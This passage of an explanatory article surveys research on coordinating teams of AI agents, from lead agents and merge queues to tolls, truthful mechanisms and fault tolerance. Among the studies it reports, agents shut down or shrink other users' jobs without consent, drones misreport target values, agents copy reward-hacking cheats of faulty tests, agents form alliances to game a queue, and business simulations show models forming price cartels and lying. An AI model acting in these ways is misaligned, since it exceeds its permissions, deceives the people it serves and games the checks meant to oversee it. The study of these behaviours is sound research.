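Many agents did nothing. The share that ever took an action fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Scores were lower where fewer agents acted and where teams spent more on jobs that never finished. These are only correlations, and the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

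The GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because at least one agent was making cuts.

A lead can make those cuts openly. Paliskara and colleagues gave teams of Claude agents a lead with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In another, it could only advise, and the users told their agents to go along with its decisions. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 per cent of the best possible value. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent, but teams of 16 did not. Advice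 alone was enough to help, as one would expect if the agents mainly lacked a plan.

The comparison with the single agent is uneven, however, because every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". That line may have encouraged the single agent to spread the budget too thinly, and with the lead's instructions it might have done as well as the leads. Errors at the model provider also removed 227 of Sonnet 5's 500 runs with a value-ranking lead that controlled all the jobs, compared with 31 of Opus 5's, so the Opus 5 result is more reliable.

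### A queue for merging code

In the second setting, four agents must each repair a software change and merge it before a deadline. Every change must first pass automatic checks, which run on one or two machines that the agents share. In an example of the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of machine time, but only 105 are available. The best plan is to drop the least valuable change, which fixes examples in the documentation, and merge the other three, one of which closes a security hole.

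The single agent heard from all four users and merged changes almost exactly in order of value. At least 97 per cent of the pairs of changes it merged were in the right order, compared with between 19 and 49 per cent for teams. Each agent in a team had heard from only one user, so it knew why its own change mattered but had to find out about the others.

The next table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved in the hardest scenario.

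| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the order and has to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead that know the order, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |

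Adding a lead without guidance made both models' teams worse. Paliskara and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that asking the lead a question and waiting for the answer can take five or ten of the 105 minutes. Another is that the machine may spend time on changes that will miss the deadline if the lead never rules anything out. The table fits the second explanation, because Opus 5's score with a lead rose from 45 to 95 per cent when the lead's first message had to drop the last change.

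A lead was not necessary, though. Across all three merge-queue scenarios, Opus 5 agents that simply knew the order averaged 96 per cent, and Sonnet 5 agents that also had to drop the last change averaged 98 per cent. The best version with a lead averaged 97 per cent for both models. The results with a stated order come from only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences mean little. All these remedies also need someone who knows the right order, which may be the hard part on a real project.

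An experiment in *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) also suggests that a lead needs something to contribute. A language model acting as the lead read a team's answers to a question, wrote guidance to each member in its own words and decided when to stop. When the agents already agreed, it stopped almost immediately and changed nothing. It seriously harmed teams that could not recover from their mistakes. With the one model that could benefit from guidance, it raised accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

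### A clinic with no free appointments

In the clinic, urgent patients call a practice that is fully booked. An agent has to move a routine appointment, give the urgent patient a place before a deadline and find the displaced patient a new time. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents.

Giving every agent three new instructions solved most of the problem. The instructions were to book before ending the call, to act on information about a patient even when it came from someone else, such as a relative, and not to send an urgent patient to any alternative to a same-day visit. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5, and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5. A single Sonnet 5 agent had a success rate of 74.2 per cent.

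The agents' mistakes show why these instructions helped. When an Opus 5 team failed an urgent patient, it had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Missing information was a smaller problem for Opus 5 than for Sonnet 5. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent came in over several calls, but by the end at least one agent knew all of them for 80 per cent of the patients Opus 5's teams failed, compared with only 47 per cent for Sonnet 5. As this would suggest, Sonnet 5 benefited more from the instruction about relatives. Its success rate was 91.8 per cent with that instruction and 82.9 per cent when Paliskara and colleagues replaced it with one about searching less.

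More messaging would probably not have helped. Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams that could, though agents without messaging could still read one another's notes on patients' records. The instruction to book first also told agents not to message colleagues until the urgent patient had a place.

Nobody tested a lead agent in the clinic. The teams with new instructions beat the single agent, so the lack of a central decision-maker was probably not the main problem. But the single agent never received those instructions, and it would probably have improved too. Paliskara and colleagues had also screened the clinic scenarios to ensure a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle them, which biased the original comparison against teams.

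Agents can find it much harder to pool what they know when the facts they all share favour the worse option. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire, in which each agent also knew something that favoured the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A lead agent would have the same trouble unless it got the others to tell it what only they knew.

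### Group orders and bookings

In the last setting, agents fill a shared food order or book accommodation for 4, 8 or 16 people, one of whom has a special request. For example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the group not to spend its budget on the certified gluten-free menu for him, because two gluten-free side dishes are enough. An order that meets his request costs $91.90 of a $92 budget, so one wrong item can put it over budget.

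A single Opus 5 agent honoured 88 per cent of such requests, while Opus 5 teams honoured 44 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 75 and 37 per cent. In nearly every team run that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent making the purchase. But an agent does not see new messages until its current turn ends. Depending on the model, the request was visible to the agent by the time it paid in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs. Teams honoured the request much less often when the agent could not yet see it.

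Paliskara and colleagues then repeated runs that had failed. The table shows how often each remedy rescued them.

| Change before the repeat run | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and sign-off by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

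Blocking checkout rescued 73.1 per cent of Opus 5's failures, but trying again without the block rescued 45.5 per cent, so the block accounts for about 28 percentage points. The lead added almost nothing. It had much less to do than the lead in the token-budget scenarios, because the rule only decided which agent could complete the purchase. A lead with unread messages can pay too early as easily as any other agent.

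Written rules helped only somewhat. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to check out until everyone had something in the order, and not to change another person's items before hearing from that person's agent. In new runs with these rules, teams honoured 58 per cent of requests with Opus 5 and 61 per cent with Sonnet 5, still well below the single agents. Most runs included at least one change that went against the request. Unlike the written rules, the block on checkout does not depend on agents remembering to follow it.

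Early checkout is the most likely cause of many of these failures, but the experiment does not prove it. When one analysis adjusted for whether the request had reached the paying agent, about 10 points of the block's benefit remained for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5. The delay may also have given other agents time to correct the order. Agents also often overrode each other's choices and made unsupported claims about people, but Paliskara and colleagues say their analyses do not establish that either behaviour caused the gap between teams and single agents.

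### Tasks that cannot all succeed

None of these remedies would have given all three users in Anthropic's rewriting experiment what they wanted. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access but worried about harming "real colleagues".

Most of the four-hour runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. A lead could have prevented the sabotage only if it had the authority to turn down two of the three users and the agents accepted its decision.

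### Large teams with one goal

Appointing a lead made little difference in an experiment where all the agents worked on the same project. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which a CEO running on the same model would share.

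The choice of model made much more difference to how well the agents worked together. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

Some work divides so easily that nobody needs to assign it. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. When they ran on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

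That difference overstates the benefit of teamwork. About half of the team's findings were outside the core code, where the lone agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so running both methods would find more than either alone. The team's main advantage may have been the freedom to look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. A lead that assigned each agent a place to look would have removed that freedom.

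### When one strong agent is enough

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the most systematic comparison between agent teams and single agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the details.

Whether an orchestrator helped depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, it could send separate agents to study regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, and then combine their findings. Success rose from 34.9 per cent with a single agent to 63.1 per cent with an orchestrated team. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. A single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe,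 placing the materials and crafting. The orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Across all six sets of tasks, orchestrated teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time and single agents 46.6 per cent.

Coordination also takes extra turns. Orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, 285 per cent more than the 7.2 for a single agent. Compared with a single agent, agents that worked independently and pooled their answers took 58 per cent more turns, and teams that combined an orchestrator with direct discussion took 515 per cent more. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same token budget, so extra turns spent on coordination left less of it for the task itself. When they mixed strong and weak models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than the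 reverse.

Their best-known result is a rule of thumb. Adding agents tends to help if a single agent succeeds at less than about 45 per cent of the tasks, and to hurt if it succeeds at more. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · b,

where b is how far the single agent's success rate is above average, in standard deviations. The benefit is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

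The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task. This test used whichever of four team structures did best, so it does not show that a lead helps when a single agent is weak. On one set of computer-administration tasks, single agents averaged only 34.4 per cent, and orchestrated teams did worse, at 27.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

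All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models will exceed 45 per cent on many of the same tasks, but the rule depends on how hard the task is for one agent, so teams could still help on harder problems. Paliskara and colleagues point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which a large number of agents produced together.

Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* An orchestrator talked to a simulated customer, a second agent handled the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and type of service, and tied in the other. In two cases the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a benefit, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best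 matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

This is strong evidence against that team but weaker evidence against orchestrators in general, because this orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database agent's tools. When it ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it.

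A team can also look better than it is when compared with a single attempt by one agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them, for example by taking the most common answer. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among the same five agents before they debated 74.7 per cent.

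Teams may still be worth the cost if they finish sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a standard formula from computing known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, s agents can finish it at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one agent. Five agents can therefore work up to 3.6 times as fast when 90 per cent of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20 per cent is. In coding tests with teams of up to five, highly parallel tasks sped up the most, though less than the formula allows, and highly serial tasks hardly sped up at all.

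A lead agent that assigns all the work can keep agents from overwriting one another's files, but one slow agent can then hold up the whole team. The lead can also crash or lose track of progress. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) proposes that agents instead keep a shared map of tasks and their dependencies, and revise it as they work. Such a map could give a team the common plan that the token-budget and merge-queue teams lacked, without making everything depend on one agent.

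## How does each fix break down?

A team that depends on one lead agent can stop working when that agent does. Tolls and trained rewards avoid this problem because they don't need a lead agent. Either a coordinator or a changed objective can still fail if it relies on wrong information, can't reach some agents, or has a faulty part, or if agents learn to get around it.

### Wrong information

A toll that varies with traffic can still work well when the authority makes quite large mistakes in setting it. Suppose the authority tries to charge the marginal-cost toll on Pigou's narrow road, but believes that traffic slows the road only half as much as it does. It charges x/2 instead of x, and drivers spread out until x + x/2 = 1, with two-thirds of them on the narrow road. The average trip takes 0.78 hours instead of the ideal 0.75. If the authority believes that traffic slows the road twice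 as much as it does, a third of drivers take the narrow road and the average is again 0.78.

A scheduler using the same mistaken assumptions would make the average trip longer than the toll would. In the first case it would assign everyone to the narrow road, for an average of 1 hour, and in the second it would assign a quarter of drivers, for an average of 0.81 hours. Drivers who pay a toll still respond to the real travel time, which corrects part of the error. The scheduler loses that correction because drivers follow their assignments, so it has to measure trips and adjust the assignments itself.

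The authority also needs to know how drivers weigh money against time. Brown and Marden (2024), in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, worked out the best toll for parallel roads when it knows only the possible range. Suppose every driver values an hour at somewhere between $10 and $100. The authority should set the toll as if they all valued it at the geometric mean, about $32. If everyone's true value is $100, 76 per cent of drivers take the narrow road, and if it is $10, only 24 per cent do. The average trip takes 0.82 hours in both cases, 9 per cent above the minimum, and no mixture of drivers does worse. If q is the lowest value of time divided by the highest, the price of anarchy is

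4/3 · (1 − √q / (1 + √q)²).

This ratio equals 1 when all drivers have the same known value of time and approaches 4/3, the figure without tolls, as the range of values widens. The result assumes that travel times are linear in traffic and that drivers use every road before the toll begins. Without the second assumption, a toll could push some drivers onto a road that was previously too slow for anyone to use.

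*Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2024) shows that, in theory, taxes can do better still, bringing traffic as close to the best pattern as the authority likes despite such uncertainty. One way is to make the charges so large that they far outweigh the differences in travel time. If the narrow road cost $2,000 times x and the wide road cost $1,000, between 50 and 53 per cent of drivers would take the narrow road, whether they valued an hour at $10 or $100. But few drivers would accept a charge of about $1,000 a trip, even with a refund.

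### Why agents misreport

A coordinator often has to rely on information from the agents, who may have a reason to lie. If a scheduler gives the faster road to whoever is in the greatest hurry, and drivers lose nothing by saying they are in a hurry, every driver will say so, and their claims won't help the scheduler choose between them.

A truthful mechanism is a set of rules under which no agent can gain by misreporting. The standard way to build one is to charge each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. In the auction of two airport slots described earlier, one airline valued a first slot at 10 and a second at 6, and gained by hiding its interest in the second. Its rival valued a single slot at 5. Under the new rule, the first airline wins both slots with honest bids and pays 5, because it deprives its rival of a slot worth 5. It gains 11. If it bids for only one slot, it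 deprives nobody and pays nothing, but gains only 10. The rival can't gain by exaggerating either, because to win a slot it would have to pay 6 for something it values at 5.

The rule works because an agent's report affects what it gets but not what it has to pay for it. It also has several requirements:

- The allocator must find the allocation that is best according to the reports, since a shortcut can bring back a reason to lie.
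- The agents must have money, or something else of value, to pay with.
- Agents must not be able to agree on their bids in secret or bid under several names.

Where these conditions don't hold, a rota may be safer, because it ignores what agents say about themselves.

Language-model agents misreport when they have the chance. In an experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, a coordinator sent the locations and values of several targets to one simulated drone, which had to pass them on to a second. Each drone's main goal was to maximize the team's total score, and its secondary goal was to maximize its own score. In one round, the first drone reported a target worth 2 as worth 0, and a target worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone chose the target worth 1 and left the better one for the first. Honest reports would have given the team the same total. Across eight runs, 72 of 128 reports were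 false. A direct channel from the coordinator to the second drone would have removed the opportunity to misreport without changing either drone's goals.

Coordinators can also go wrong when the information they receive is honest but unclear. When a user gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an ambiguous request directly, it asked what the user meant. When it was the first agent in a team that booked trips or placed trades, it didn't ask in any of 12 runs, three in each of four scenarios. For example, it picked one of the many places called Springfield, and the booking agents proceeded on that guess. The prompts did not tell the agents to ask, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so this may be easy to fix.

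Teams can be just as slow to drop an instruction that has become wrong. In the same series of experiments, three agents traded shares under a mistaken opening strategy, such as never selling, while the news grew steadily less favorable to it. The agents changed strategy early in only one of 12 runs.

### Agents out of reach

On Pigou's roads, a toll that applies to only half the drivers works as well as a dispatcher who controls half the cars. The drivers who would have to pay take the wide road, and the average trip still takes 3/4 of an hour.

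When a toll or dispatcher covers only some drivers, those drivers bear the whole burden, like a lone altruist among defectors, so they have a strong reason to avoid the toll or leave the dispatcher's service. A mediator that acts only when everyone delegates to it breaks down much sooner, because a single refusal stops it from acting.

On more complicated networks, a toll that reaches only some drivers can be worse than no toll. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) gives an example with two routes across a city. Each route combines a street that slows down with traffic and a road that always takes an hour. A link that takes no time connects the two streets, so drivers can use both and avoid the hour-long roads. Drivers can also take a three-hour bypass. Without tolls, drivers split evenly between the two routes, each street takes an hour, and every trip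 takes two hours.

Suppose the authority charges the marginal-cost toll on both streets, but half the drivers ignore it. These drivers use both streets, which still takes them 2 hours and keeps each street as busy as before. For the other half, either route would take 2 hours plus a toll equivalent to 1 more hour, so the empty 3-hour bypass is just as good. They all end up taking it, and the average trip rises from 2 hours to 2.5.

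Brown and Marden proved that if some drivers may be almost indifferent to money, any rule that sets each road's toll using only that road's data, and improves the worst case across all networks, must make traffic worse on some network. Parallel roads are an exception, because versions of the marginal-cost toll never make traffic worse there. A dispatcher who controlled the same half of the drivers and knew the whole network would keep them off the bypass. But the dispatcher's advantage comes from knowing the network, and a toll authority with that knowledge could also avoid the harmful toll.

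### Faulty workers and faulty leads

A faulty agent does less damage when another agent can compare its work with a third agent's. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six teams of language-model agents on coding, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

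| Structure of the team | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| All agents discuss as equals | 10.5% |
| A higher-level agent oversees the others | 5.5% |

The researchers attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same question and can discard a bad one. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because their conclusion reports larger falls for hierarchies, 9.2 and 12.1 per cent.

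This is evidence that a coordinator protects a team against bad workers, but not that the team can survive a bad coordinator. In a smaller test on writing code, the researchers moved the fault to the agent that gave out the tasks. One of the two teams scored 25.3 out of 100, compared with 29.3 when the fault was in the agent doing the work. The other scored 22.0, compared with 26.8. Neither team was a hierarchy, and nobody tested a faulty agent at the top of one.

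The researchers also found that faulty agents did much less harm when they told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that checked all messages. In one coding team, a faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. Without them, a comment saying that someone had already corrected a bug was enough to make all six teams accept code that still contained it. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so current teams may be harder to mislead.

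*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found a different ranking when the messages were at fault instead of the agents. The study covers more than 29,000 runs, many of them with a message lost, delayed or altered. Under these faults, flat teams still succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for teams that worked in sequence and 3.2 per cent for hierarchies. Most of the difference came from the last step, where one agent hands its evidence to another that checks it or makes a decision. In administrative tasks, losing that message reduced the hierarchies' success to zero, while flat teams still succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time.

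The two studies are consistent if a team's safety depends on having a second source for anything important rather than on whether it has a boss. The hierarchies that coped well had several agents working on the same question, and the flat teams that did so could get the same evidence by another route. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

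About a fifth of these failures gave no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong, rising to about three-quarters when part of a message was missing. Failures can also be hard to notice when a lead sends a task to the wrong agent, because the result often still looks plausible (*OrchestraBench*, 2026).

Mistakes by the orchestrator are also common. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) sorted the failures of four teams orchestrated by GPT-4o into the orchestrator's planning errors and errors by the agents that carried out the plan. The orchestrator caused most of the failures in every team, including 79.0 per cent in one that searched for information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an orchestrator's failure affects more of the system than a worker's.

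*PANDA* (2026) proposes recruiting backup agents and saving the orchestrator's plan with another agent, so that a replacement can take over after a crash. But if the orchestrator's plan was bad, the replacement would continue to follow it.

Changing the agents' objectives spreads the risk only if their errors differ. If one driver in a hundred has a badly trained objective, the other 99 can adjust, but if all of them learned from the same faulty reward, they all make the same mistake. The shared reward is then a single point of failure, even without a coordinator. Someone who deliberately corrupts one agent's objective controls that agent, but corrupting a shared reward or a coordinator may let them influence the whole group.

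### Too much deference and too little leadership

Agents can make a bad lead agent more dangerous by trusting it too readily. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had five agents work in sequence on a patient's treatment plan. The second agent recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for errors, and the fifth made the final choice. When their instructions did not mention the third agent's seniority, the team chose correctly in all ten runs. When the instructions described that agent as highly experienced, but also warned that authorities can be mistaken, the team chose the wrong plan in all ten.

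The fourth agent was a weak safeguard from the start because it was told to check only for problems such as allergies and wrong doses. Even so, the description alone reversed the result. An agent that checks a lead's decisions should probably see the evidence without being told who is senior.

A coordinator can also fail by doing too little. In another experiment, three agents with conflicting cultural rules had ten rounds to plan a festival. For example, one wanted a large performance at midday, while another insisted on silence then. A fourth agent summarised their positions and scored their agreement out of 10. When it did only this, one of three runs reached a score of 8, and that run did not stay there reliably. When it also suggested compromises, all three runs passed 8 and mostly stayed between 9 and 10. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the agent that suggested the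 compromises also gave the scores.

### Getting around the fix

An agent with a new objective may find a way to satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this behavior spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent therefore could not pass all the tests honestly.

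Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When agents running this model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. But when Vaid added a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

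Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid then added a reviewer, another language-model agent that read the code and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record still cheated. They probably did so because the record contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass.

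Warnings from honest teammates helped more, as long as they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it. In another experiment, where the record showed no acceptance, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only if it also passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

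Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes was much less affected. In networks of 256 agents, where the record never showed an acceptance, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when those networks moved to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

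These results do not apply to every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a test that only a cheat could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

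Agents can also exploit a scheduler's rules. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three agents, each needing 10 hours, queue for a processor with 20 hours of cheap time. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent promoted the third ahead of the second, and in one log it gave its reason as "Creating an ally". The third often promoted the first in return. When promotions were free, the pair tended to use up all the cheap time, and the second agent could not afford to finish. Charging $80 per promotion helped in this small test by making the alliance short-lived.

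## What side effects does each fix have?

Charging $80 for a promotion gave the agents in that queue a reason to hold back. People often already hold back out of guilt or to avoid trouble, and a charge can weaken those motives. Training and coordinators also have side effects, which can matter even when a fix works.

### When a fine becomes a price

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 pm, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least 10 minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time), added to their monthly bill. The fine ended after twelve weeks.

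The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The fine appeared to work in its first week, when late arrivals fell to 6.5 per centre, but by the fourth week they had reached 17.

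Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract stated the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents could worry that the owner would do something serious if they were late too often. The fine gave them reason to believe that nothing worse than the fine would happen. They gradually tested this by coming late more often, and their old worry did not return when the fine ended.

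In the prisoner's dilemma, this can make a small fine fail. Suppose that guilt or worry lowers a prisoner's payoff from defecting by 1.5. Defecting is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 against a cooperator and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 against a defector. Cooperating is worth 2 and 0, so the prisoner cooperates. If a fine of 0.8 replaces the guilt instead of adding to it, defecting is worth 2.2 and 0.2, so the prisoner defects. A fine above 1 would still work, as it does for prisoners who feel no guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise find it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

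Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on who pays and where the money goes. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some owed the partner nothing, some owed a low payment, and some owed a payment in proportion to the extra work. On average, people did the same amount of work in all three cases, but the payments made selfish people more reliable and people who cared about others less reliable.

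The people who cared about others became more reliable when the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, because they could no longer see it as buying their way out of the task. In contracts like the one between the two prisoners, compensating the other prisoner may also make defecting seem acceptable.

The timing of a charge may matter too. In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) let people take money from someone else and charged them the same amount either beforehand, as a fee, or afterwards, as a fine. The fee significantly reduced the total people took, but the fine had no significant overall effect, so a fee is not always worse than a fine. New York's toll is a fee of this kind, and it probably displaced little guilt, since few drivers thought it wrong to drive into Manhattan.

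### Training that affects more than its target

An internal change can alter behaviour the designer did not intend to change, because a model applies what it has learned to other tasks. Vaid's agents, for example, sometimes carried cheating over to a new problem. Anthropic found a similar effect from training meant to make a model better at business.

The evidence comes partly from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. In some versions, it competes with other models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

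Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. It later concluded that this training had "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported this in the Opus 4.8 system card, which describes its tests of the model and is quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

In the simulation, Andon Labs found no lying or attempts to gain power by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the bad behaviours disappeared, but the price-fixing did not.

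The change also made the model easier to cheat. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes the weaker business results to both problems, but some of the decline came from the reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

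It is less clear how far the dishonesty spread beyond business. Opus 4.8 was more honest in other work too. When a program had silently switched to substitute data, for example, Opus 4.8 reported the problem 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Opus 4.7. Thezvi partly credits the removal of the training, but Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, so this comparison cannot show how much the removal contributed. Thezvi also suspects that the removal made Opus 4.8 easier to mislead with instructions hidden in web pages and files. In one set of tests, the failure rate rose from 0.07 to 0.26 per cent.

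The problem persisted in later models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. Andon Labs does not know whether Fable 5's training again included business skills.

A model can be good at business without cheating customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, while Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 over six competitive runs. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills and keeps the model honest.

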